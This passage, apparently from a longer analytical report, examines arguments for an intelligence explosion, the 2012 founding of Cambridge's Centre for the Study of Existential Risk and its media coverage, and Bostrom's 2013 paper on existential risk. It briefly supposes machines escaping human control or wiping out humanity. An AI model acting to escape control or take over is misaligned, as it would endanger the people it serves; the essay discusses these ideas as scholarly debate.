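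Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up and one tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The table applies this rule to research, assuming that the steps happen one after another and that machines instantly complete every step that can be sped up. The last column shows how long a century's worth of progress would then take.

| Share of the work that cannot be sped up | Greatest possible speed-up | Time for a century of progress |
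|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 years |
| 20% | 5 times | 20 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 10 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 5 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 year |

The bottlenecks Thorstad considers likely include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. These would greatly limit an explosion that needs new hardware at every step. They would have less effect on improvements that use existing computers, though he thinks some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. The table shows that a bottleneck can prevent a weekend takeover and still allow a large acceleration. Researchers can also reduce a bottleneck's share by finding ways round it.

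Physical limits will eventually stop any improvement. Thorstad notes that some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The important question is whether the limits come before or after superintelligence. Hutter thought that the computers of 2012 were so far from the limits of physics that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still change the world enormously. Even if one way to improve chips is exhausted, others may not be close to their limits.

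Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power produced linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling underground oil. These results make it hard to argue that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power, but they do not rule out that machines with better algorithms could improve much more efficiently.

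Finally, Thorstad examines Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing worked when the subject was new and easy discoveries were still available. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but far worse at designing computers, so the example does not show that design ability rises with intelligence. It also isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything, which makes them poor evidence for a process in which each machine designs the next. This criticism is convincing and leaves Chalmers's crucial assumption with little direct support, though it does not show that the assumption is false.

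Thorstad finds the same weakness in Bostrom's 2014 argument, which calculates how fast AI will improve by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the first emulated brain would be easy to improve. Thorstad agrees that some gains might come quickly, but points out that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to follow.

### AI research done by AI

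Some defenders of the hypothesis have responded by giving up its most extreme form or by arguing that the danger does not depend on it. *rebooting the singularity* announces a paper in which Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author answer recent philosophical critics. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong version and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when very rapid growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improving AI could become capable enough to affect safety within a short time.

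A commenter on Davidson's paper questioned whether twice as much computing would provide twice as many useful researchers, since AI systems often need exponentially more computing for linear gains in accuracy, and identical copies share the same blind spots. The co-author replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could work on different tasks at the same time, while a company that hires more and more people has to accept less talented ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava might be nearly as useful as the co-author claimed, but expected a company full of them to suffer from groupthink. Copies are probably most useful in projects with many separate experiments, and least useful where progress depends on a single new idea.

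By late 2026, AI systems do much of the programming that goes into their successors, which supports Chalmers's claim that machines can take part in designing more capable machines. It does not yet establish the proportionality thesis, since a system can write most of a laboratory's code without making its research much faster. If programming took up half the time in a project, automating all of it would at most double the speed. The rest of the work includes running large experiments on scarce computers, deciding which results matter, and producing chips. To test proportionality, researchers would have to measure whether each generation of AI shortens the time needed to make an equally large improvement in the next, after allowing for any increase in staff and computing power.

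Experts were divided before this change had gone far. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion after machines reach human level. In this argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median researcher put the chance that the argument is broadly correct between 41 and 60 percent, as in two earlier rounds, the first in 2016. By the rule in the table, such a speedup is possible only if less than a tenth of the work resists being sped up. The researchers therefore gave substantial weight to a demanding version of the last step in Chalmers's argument, although their answers are opinions, not measurements of AI research.

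*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a future in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years. By the same rule, a century of progress could fit into five years only if at most 5 percent of the work stayed at its old speed. This future doesn't require one machine to escape control within days. The paper lists dangers that include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to claim resources in space. Several of these would harm people through other technologies or through governments, so anyone ranking the risks would have to decide whether a plague designed with AI counts as a risk from AI or from biotechnology.

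## Did the founders of the Cambridge centre agree that AI came first?

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did not agree on whether AI or biotechnology was the greater danger, and they planned to study both there. Jaan Tallinn worried mainly about AI, while Martin Rees worried more about biology. Huw Price, who introduced them, wrote mostly about AI but was less pessimistic about it than Tallinn.

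### From a Copenhagen taxi to a Cambridge centre

Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen on 30 August 2011 that he feared people would create machines more intelligent than themselves, and that the machines would then wipe them out. A physicist in the audience described the talk the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had no doubt that such machines would arrive in the near future, and wished more people would think about the risk. The physicist expected them to take much longer, and did not really see why it would matter if a more intelligent species took over.

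Price met Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer, on his way from Australia to a chair of philosophy at Cambridge. As he recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for the *New York Times*, they shared a taxi and he asked what Tallinn was working on. Price already knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with a career in software. He also knew Rees slightly, and knew Rees had written about how technology might threaten human survival. He thought he could help bring the two men together.

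Tallinn lectured in Cambridge on 1 February 2012. According to *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), he said that the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI was unknown but above zero, and that this was enough to make it worth attention. He thought such a machine would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program. John Naughton, in *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?* (Memex), found the audience "intrigued but unconvinced". He observed that scientists already worried about runaway biotechnology and nanotechnology, and wondered whether people dismissed AI only because they could not imagine a machine cleverer than themselves. A colleague of his thought an ordinary computer virus that sent some physical system out of control was a more plausible way to wipe out life, and called advanced AI a distraction from that threat.

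That spring Price, Rees and Tallinn announced the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk on a website. Skeptical Science's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* reproduces their statement, which lists dangers from AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. The founders listed AI first but did not rank the dangers, and wrote that it was hard to assess how serious they all were. Their advisers included Bostrom, Chalmers, the geneticist George Church and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, so the publications that people credit with AI's rise came partly from one circle. Muehlhauser passed on the news in *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, a short notice on the forum LessWrong, and warned that the centre's output would depend hugely on whom it chose to run it.

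The launch most people remember came in the last week of November 2012. One participant in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a LessWrong discussion from that week, found 119 news sources covering the story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, explained that the founders had run a deliberate media campaign. He added that the centre did not yet exist in any practical sense. It had no staff, had published nothing, and was still raising its first money.

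The centre had no research findings in 2012, but it could use the reputations of its founders and the university to persuade people, and Price was open about wanting to do so. In the University of Cambridge announcement, he worried that people dismissed these dangers as science fiction, and hoped that Cambridge would give them "prominence and academic respectability".

The centre was slow to gain money and staff. Tallinn provided the seed funding, and in 2013 a Cambridge humanities institute agreed to host the centre, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its acting manager. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that bids to the European Research Council and a British research council had both failed, although reviewers ranked them highly. He attributed the European failure partly to the large sum requested for work outside the traditional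 academic disciplines. Early in 2014 he announced in *Cambridge (England) lecture* that he would take six months' leave from Oxford, starting in April, to work on setting up the centre. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later paid for five postdoctoral researchers, he said in an interview for the foundation. Their subjects included ways to spot new risks early, responsible innovation, and decision theory applied to AI.

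### What the university announced

The November 2012 announcement begins with Good's 1965 paper. About half of its twenty paragraphs are about machine intelligence, and most of the others are about technology in general or the centre itself. The body of the article mentions biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change in one sentence, which ends with "even artificial intelligence", as though AI were the most surprising item. The list omits nuclear war. The article explains in some detail why Price and Tallinn feared AI, but not how an engineered disease might kill everyone.

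Price and Tallinn had already made several of the arguments that August in *Artificial intelligence*, an article in The Conversation that recommends Chalmers's 2010 paper to readers who want a thorough analysis. They argue that evolution has already produced human intelligence in a container the size of a skull, so it is physically possible and doesn't need an enormous machine. They add that computing power doubles about every two years while human intelligence stays fixed, so they thought it irresponsible to assume that computing power would never reach the human level.

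The argument about skulls is sound but limited, and the argument about curves treats computing power as a measure of intelligence. At one doubling every two years, computers would be about half a million times as powerful in 2050 as in 2012. Whether that is enough depends on how far computers were from matching human intelligence. Price and Tallinn had admitted in August that nobody knew this, because nobody understood exactly how human thought differed from the learning algorithms of the time.

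Price then used gorillas to make the point that Salamon and Bostrom had made with forests, that a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. Gorillas are dying out mainly because people control the environment and arrange it to suit themselves, not because many people wish them harm. But people will design the machines, whereas gorillas did not build human beings or choose what human beings would want. Price and Tallinn themselves took this difference as a reason for hope. Gorillas have also declined gradually, so the comparison gives more support to the claim that people could lose control of their future than to the claim that they would die out quickly.

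The last argument is that uncertainty is itself a reason for research. Price conceded that nobody could confidently predict a disaster from AI, but said that this uncertainty, with so much at stake, was why people needed to understand the risk better. In August he and Tallinn had compared AI to a suspicious package, which the police send an expensive robot to examine even though very few such packages turn out to be bombs.

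This argument for spending a little money on research is hard to fault. But it applies equally well to any poorly understood danger with very high stakes, and on their website the founders applied it to everything on their list. Deciding which danger should come first would require at least rough probabilities, or some idea of how much research could reduce each risk. The argument starts from the premise that nobody has the probabilities, so it can justify a centre for studying all these dangers but not putting any one of them first.

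### Tallinn's remark about cancer and heart disease

Reporters made much of a remark that Price attributed to Tallinn in the announcement. In his pessimistic moments, Tallinn thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from either cancer or heart disease. Two months later, Price wrote instead that Tallinn had thought the chance "as high as" that of dying from heart disease or cancer, and noted that Tallinn was not always so pessimistic.

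Tallinn compared AI with common causes of individual death. He did not mention nuclear war or engineered diseases, so someone could agree with his remark and still think that an engineered disease was more likely than AI to end humanity. An AI accident could also kill Tallinn without killing everyone.

The remark still implies a very high estimate if he meant it literally. Heart disease and cancer each cause very roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, about five times the 5 percent chance of extinction through AI that participants gave in the 2008 Oxford survey. Anyone who believed this would probably rank AI above the other dangers, unless they were extremely pessimistic about those too. But this inference relies on a mood that Tallinn described in a taxi. In his Cambridge lecture, where he had time to make his case, he claimed only that the probability was above zero.

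### How far Price agreed with Tallinn

Price's opinion was milder. In a spring 2012 interview, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*, the philosopher Tim Crane asked him what existential risks were. Price began with a biological risk, that people might create organisms based on something other than DNA, against which our bodies would have no defence. He then described Tallinn's fear that a machine able to rewrite its own code might run out of control and quickly cause an ecological catastrophe. "I'm not at all convinced myself," he said, though he expected machines to become a lot smarter than people within a century or two and wanted philosophers to think about this well in advance.

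In the *New York Times*, Huw Price wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been when they shared a taxi. But he also saw no good grounds for confidence that people would fare reasonably well once superior machines arrived. He argued that human intelligence evolved under severe constraints, since a brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on a modest number of calories and develop by small changes from whatever came before. Machines face different constraints and might do what brains do much faster and better. If they did, he argued, people would lose the one advantage that has kept them safe, because their control of the planet depends on their intelligence.

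Like Chalmers, he judged machines by what they do. He wrote that what matters is whether a machine can control the environment better than people can, which it might do without being able to write philosophy or appreciate beauty. He challenged those who doubted that AI would ever reach that point to say how far a machine could get on the scale from fish to early mammals to humans, and then to name the next ability that evolution produced but no machine could have.

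This moves the burden of proof onto the sceptic, and Price asked more than once whether readers would bet their grandchildren's lives on the sceptic being right. The question is fair, but it applies to other technologies too. In the same essay, Price mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who was most worried about bacteria that somebody might design, by mistake or on purpose, once the tools became almost as easy to use as a phone app. The zoologist found AI comparatively far-fetched, though he admitted he was no expert. Price had met many scholars who thought existential risks were important, and he was struck by how much they differed about which were the most pressing, but he did not try to settle the matter.

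Price defined existential risks as those that arise from human technology, which leaves out asteroids and volcanoes. He defended this choice by saying that natural dangers were better studied and arguably smaller. Rees agreed. He told WNYC Studios in a radio interview after the launch that asteroids are no more likely to hit us than they were to hit the Neanderthals, and he worried more about the dangers that people bring upon themselves. So the founders agreed that human technology was a greater danger than nature, but this left open which technology was worst.

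### Rees and biological dangers

In the LessWrong discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Price and Tallinn were very concerned about AI, while Rees's "no.1 concern" was biological risks. Price also noted in print that biotechnology got the most attention in Rees's work.

In 2002 Rees predicted that an act of bioterrorism, or an error with a biological agent, would cause a million casualties in a single event that began by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, for $400 that would go to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, reports that Covid-19 did far more damage than the bet required, but that the terms excluded natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two agreed to wait because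 they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

The bet shows that Rees took biological disasters very seriously, but he was betting on a global catastrophe that humanity would easily survive, since a million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive in 2020. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. Someone who accepted those estimates could take Rees's side of the bet and still share Tallinn's fear of extinction, so the two founders may have disagreed less than it seems.

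Rees's other statements suggest that there was still a real difference. The table lists the dangers he warned of in the radio interview, *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* (2013), *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (2014), and the abstract of a Harvard lecture, *Catastrophic Risks* (2014). They appear in the order he mentioned them, without repetitions.

| Occasion | Dangers, in Rees's order |
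|---|---|
| Interview with WNYC Studios after the launch | Nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyber-terrorism, climate change, computer networks with a mind of their own |
| Essay by Rees, 2013 | Ecological shocks, cyber-, bio- and nanotechnology, nuclear war, a computer network with a mind of its own |
| Interview with Rees, January 2014 | Extreme climate change, cyber-attacks, viruses made in home laboratories, AI smarter than people |
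| Lecture by Rees, November 2014 | Nuclear weapons, biotechnology, advanced AI, geo-engineering |

Rees mentioned AI last on the first three occasions and hedged each time, though the order in which someone mentions things is weak evidence of how he ranks them. On the radio he said that AI might or might not be science fiction. In the 2013 essay he gave it a single question near the end, calling it "another SF scenario", and gave nuclear war several paragraphs. He wrote that our species would surely not survive unscathed for long in a world where children design organisms as casually as they once played with chemistry sets. When the radio presenter asked which existential risk he considered least probable, he chose the runaway computer, and said he hoped that its probability was zero but did not know.

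Part of the disagreement was about timing. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, from when the centre was still an early-stage initiative, Rees said he did not expect a singularity by the middle of the century, though he did expect robots with superhuman intellects within a few centuries. He wanted people to keep robots as "idiot savants", much better than us at calculation but unable to outwit us, so he evidently saw some danger in robots that could. If superintelligence is centuries away, biotechnology has far longer to do damage first, and it can easily be the greater risk this century even if AI is the greater risk in the long run.

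Rees's writings therefore support what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price said about him, although he often named nuclear war and cyber-attacks alongside biology and seldom ranked the dangers explicitly. In his abstract of November 2014, he treated AI more seriously, as one of several technologies that might be even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he still mentioned biotechnology first.

### How a list of dangers became a story about robots

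The BBC headlined its report *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* and illustrated it with a picture of the Terminator. The report says the centre will study biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. The founders' website lists the same dangers along with AI, which the BBC presumably left off its list because it was already in the headline.

Other outlets focused more on AI. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots taking* (2012) cited the BBC and began with robots taking over the world "Terminator style", although it later mentioned biotechnology and climate change. IT Pro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* opens by describing a centre for studying the dangers of advanced AI and how AI could "threaten our own existence". Price had used those words in the university's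 announcement, but about human technologies in general.

Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* reported that a centre for "Terminator studies" would examine the "four greatest threats" to humanity: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), an agency story, gave the same four and credited the *Daily Mail*. Neither the announcement nor the website had called any dangers the greatest, and both had included nanotechnology and left out nuclear war. A reader could easily have taken the list in the news stories for a ranking by Cambridge scientists with AI at the top.

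One participant in the LessWrong discussion went through the 16 stories linked there. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven mentioned them in the text. Only *New Scientist* had neither a Terminator picture nor any reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its report, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan 2012), gave equal weight to robots, nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the pattern is clear enough. Rees wrote the *Guardian* article himself and concentrated on other dangers, yet the Terminator still appeared in the header. The same participant wondered whether this reflected a difference of opinion among the founders.

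The university had emphasised AI before journalists did, leading with Good and giving them pages of material about intelligent machines, including a mention of his work as an adviser on *2001*. The founders' quotations added to this emphasis. In the Fox News story, Price talks about machines that outperform people, in words that closely follow his August article with Tallinn. Rees says only that people worry too much about carcinogens and train crashes and ignore rare disasters, a point that is hard to illustrate with a picture.

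Some later coverage was more balanced. After the founders' first public lecture, in February 2014, Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* opened with two scenarios, one in which supercomputers destroy their creators and one in which a man-made virus wipes out life on earth.

Rees had noticed the problem soon after the launch. His radio interview began with a clip from *The Terminator*, and when the presenter admitted that journalists love stories of imminent destruction, Rees replied that pictures of robots made this one especially attractive. He saw this as a reason for academics to decide which risks were serious, since the ones that appealed most to journalists might be the least probable.

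## What did Bostrom's 2013 paper put first?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk as a whole should come before almost anything else people do for humanity's benefit. He did not argue that AI should come first among those risks. Readers could accept the paper whether they shared Tallinn's fear of machines or Rees's fear of engineered diseases, and Bostrom thanked Rees, among others, for comments.

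The paper began as a 2011 draft called *The concept of existential risk*. In its abstract, Bostrom promised to elaborate a concept and describe the challenges that various risks pose. By December, he had substantially rewritten the draft and given it a bolder title, according to the LessWrong discussion *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"*. The second draft's abstract introduced maxipok, his rule for choosing between actions. The journal *Global Policy* published the paper in February 2013 under a milder title, but Bostrom barely softened the claim. In his summary for policymakers, he still says one can make a moral case that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good".

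Careful writers who cite the paper distinguish the claim that existential risks are important from the claim that AI is the leading one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, cites Bostrom's paper for the first claim and other works, including the 2008 Oxford survey, for the second.

### Scope, severity and probability

As in 2002, Bostrom sorts risks by scope and severity, and a risk's seriousness also depends on its probability. In the 2013 version, scope extends to future generations. An existential risk affects all or nearly all future generations, so it is more serious than a recession or a local war of the same probability. But AI, engineered diseases and asteroids all belong in the same corner of Bostrom's diagram, so they could be ranked only by probability.

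Bostrom gives a probability only for all existential risks together. He reports that people who had examined the question typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20 percent, and he stresses that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. One of his two sources is the 2008 survey, whose median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. The other is the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. Over a century this comes to

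1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The Stern Review used its figure to decide how much weight to give future costs, which is a weaker basis than a study of actual hazards.

Bostrom thinks human activity accounts for most existential risk. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. If they had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. With a 0.1 percent chance per century, it would have been about 14 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably well below 1 percent per century, and studies of asteroids and supervolcanoes also suggest a low risk. Bostrom acknowledges that the survival record might look reassuring even if humanity had been lucky, because only survivors can look back on it.

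People have no comparable record of surviving new technologies, so Bostrom treats them as risky until someone can show that they are safe, as he did with the first atomic test.

He adds that a reassuring analysis can be wrong. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the real danger is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk from AI just because it is hard to quantify, but it applies equally to synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

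### Parfit's two wars

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to show why extinction is so much worse than other disasters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite.

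If one counts only the people alive in 2013, Parfit looks wrong. Of about 7 billion people, the smaller war kills 6.93 billion, and the larger war kills only 70 million more. But the larger war also prevents everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. With lifespans of a hundred years, that allows

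10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

On this count, going from 99 to 100 percent killed loses more than a million times as many lives as going from peace to 99 percent. The conclusion depends on the survivors of the war that kills 99 percent eventually rebuilding. Bostrom expects civilization to recover eventually even from a complete collapse, unless something specific prevented it.

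Bostrom's most conservative estimate is 10¹⁶ human lives. He puts the lower limit at 10³⁴ years of human life if people settle other planets, and at 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, if future minds run on computers. For the last estimate, he assumes that a star can power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. If stars last 5 billion years on average, each would provide 5 × 10³⁴ years of life, and about 10¹⁹ stars would provide the total. He also gives the total as 10⁷¹ operations, but that would run human minds for only 10⁵⁴ seconds, not years.

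### The value of a very small reduction

Bostrom multiplies these populations by very small reductions in the probability of catastrophe. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves 10⁸ lives on average, or a hundred million, which is the paper's figure.

For digital minds, Bostrom assumes only a 1 percent chance that the estimate of 10⁵² lives is correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then considers reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The table compares the results with the figures he gives in the paper and in *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), published on his website.

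| Case | Expected lives at stake | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Bostrom's figure in the paper | Bostrom's figure in the FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| Digital minds | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The FAQ's figure for people on Earth is a hundred times too large. Reducing the risk by one millionth, instead of one millionth of a percentage point, would give exactly that number, so Bostrom probably overlooked the percentage. His result for digital minds is ten billion times too small in both places. A reader on a forum about effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, noticed this and asked for help in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Someone confirmed the reader's arithmetic.

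These errors don't change Bostrom's conclusion, because even the smallest figure is enormous compared with what most charities can achieve. But they show that intuition is little help to readers with numbers of this size.

### Maxipok

Bostrom concludes that anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind should make reducing existential risk a dominant consideration. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

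Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can rule out that a vacuum collapse began in some remote galaxy a billion years ago and is about to destroy the Earth. Since this could happen whatever people do, under maximin they would choose the action that is best if the end is near, and Bostrom says they might as well start partying. Under maxipok, people work only on the risks they can affect.

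Bostrom had written earlier, in a passage quoted in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". By 2013 he called maxipok a rule of thumb "at best" and accepted that there are other moral ends.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that maxipok can lead people to make poor or even harmful choices, because it ignores differences between futures that all count as OK. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future would then be half as good as the best possible one. Raising that chance to 81 percent would add 0.5 percent of the best possible value (0.01 × 0.5). Making that future 60 percent as good as the best, instead of 50, would add 8 percent (0.8 × 0.1). The second change is worth sixteen times as much, but someone following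 maxipok would choose the first. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, they add that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in this century, so people may have opportunities to make such improvements.

The objection in *Against Maxipok* has less force if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. A participant in its forum discussion replied that the paper argues against a stronger rule than Bostrom had proposed. The participant also thought that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it could have been. Many such futures would be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, so maxipok would count them. The reply is fair to Bostrom's 2013 wording, but it is an open question whether lasting mistakes usually lose that much value.

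### Four ways to lose the future

Maxipok covers more than extinction. Bostrom replaced his 2002 classes of existential risk (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four new ones, defined in terms of technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
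| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | A disaster leaves no survivors |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilization collapses for good, or a stable world regime blocks new technology |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but can never achieve more than a small part of the possible value | Machines without consciousness replace people |
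| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile extraterrestrials arrive |

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, because he sees no reason to think that what people value depends on biology. In the FAQ, he says that people could even replace themselves with intelligent machines, and that this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the second draft pointed out that this definition creates a difficulty with AI. A hostile AI is also intelligent and from Earth, so if machines killed every human being and then settled the galaxy, intelligent life would have survived.

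As a case of flawed realization, Bostrom imagines that machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but that the machines are built in a way that leaves them without conscious experience. They might be very wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody of moral importance would be there to enjoy the wealth. In less extreme versions, the machines are conscious but much less happy than they could have been, or happy but without something else that a good future needs. Machines could also start well and then degrade over time through harmful competition with one another.

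Bostrom acknowledges that whether such a future is a catastrophe depends partly on values. Someone who values knowledge or complexity even if nobody experiences it might not consider a galaxy of unconscious machines worthless. The answer also depends on whether the machines would be conscious. Bostrom says that uncertainty about values should count in the same way as uncertainty about facts, so a future that might be terrible is a risk even if it would in fact be fine.

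Never developing AI could also be a catastrophe under this scheme. A mature civilization would be able to build superintelligent minds, even if it chose not to. A permanent ban that kept humanity from ever gaining this and similar abilities could therefore amount to permanent stagnation. In the FAQ, Bostrom rejects stopping technological progress in general but thinks it makes sense to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

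Under Bostrom's classification, AI could cause an existential catastrophe in ways other than extinction. A pandemic seems unlikely to cause a flawed realization, but a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Bostrom thinks all four classes could involve similarly enormous losses and gives no probability for any of them, so his classification does not show which hazard is worst overall.

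### Why the size of the future does not rank AI above pandemics

The enormous numbers might seem to favour AI, because people often discuss them together. But they apply to anything that could cause extinction. If N is the number of future lives and Δp is the amount by which a project reduces the chance of extinction, the project saves N × Δp lives on average. The value of an AI project relative to a pandemic project is then

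(N × Δp for AI) ÷ (N × Δp for pandemics) = Δp for AI ÷ Δp for pandemics.

When two projects to reduce existential risk are compared, the number of future lives at stake cancels out, whether it is 10¹⁶ or 10⁵². The comparison then depends on how much each project reduces the risk, which Bostrom does not estimate for any hazard.

Even a reliable ranking of risks by probability would not be enough to decide where to spend money. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 percent from AI and 2 percent from engineered diseases, and that a million dollars would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI or one thousandth of the risk from disease. Spending it on AI would lower the risk by 0.0005 percentage points, while spending it on disease would lower the risk by 0.002 points, four times as much, even though AI is the larger danger.

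Specialists in biology have used the same kind of multiplier. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes a widely cited calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefit of spending $250 billion to prevent biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would remove 1 percent of the risk and that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another million years (10¹⁶ years of life). In their most favourable case, each year of life saved cost 12.5 cents. If the assumed future is large enough, a modest reduction in any extinction risk appears cost-effective.

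N cancels exactly only if both disasters destroy the same future. Bostrom notes that another intelligent species might evolve after humanity died out, though he considers this far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died too. A superintelligence that took the planet apart would kill the apes, so extinction by AI could be somewhat worse than extinction by a disease that killed only humans. But even if apes had a 50 percent chance of producing an equally good civilization, extinction by AI would be only twice as bad, and a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about the probabilities.

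### What the paper and its FAQ say about AI

In the introduction, Bostrom names biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence, in that order, as technologies that appear to carry significant existential risks. Near the end, he worries that new research money would go to minor risks that established disciplines find easy to study. He lists five "far more important" areas that might lose out: machine superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and synthetic biology.

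Between these lists, AI moves from last to first and biology moves from first to last. In 2002 Bostrom said his order indicated approximate likelihood, but he doesn't say that about either list here. The later list puts superintelligence in a top group, above risks that are easier to study, but doesn't rank AI first within that group.

Bostrom's FAQ answers a question about the biggest existential risks without ranking them. It names synthetic biology, nanotechnology weapons and machine superintelligence, then lists other possible risks, including nuclear arms races, climate change and the unwise use of human enhancement. He adds that some of the biggest risks may not have been discovered yet. Anyone who believes that has little reason to be confident about which risk comes first.

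Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom presents AI more often as something a successful civilization would have than as a danger. He expects a technologically mature civilization to be fairly safe, partly because it would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, and so would foresee threats better. The main text doesn't explain how a badly designed machine might kill everyone, although he had set out the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* the year before.

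The technological danger Bostrom describes most fully is an invention that gives many people enormous destructive power. He compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a harmful invention that is easy to make and hard to defend against. The atomic bomb could have been a black ball, but it requires rare and expensive material. A virus that anyone could make in a home laboratory fits the description of a black ball better than a superintelligence does.

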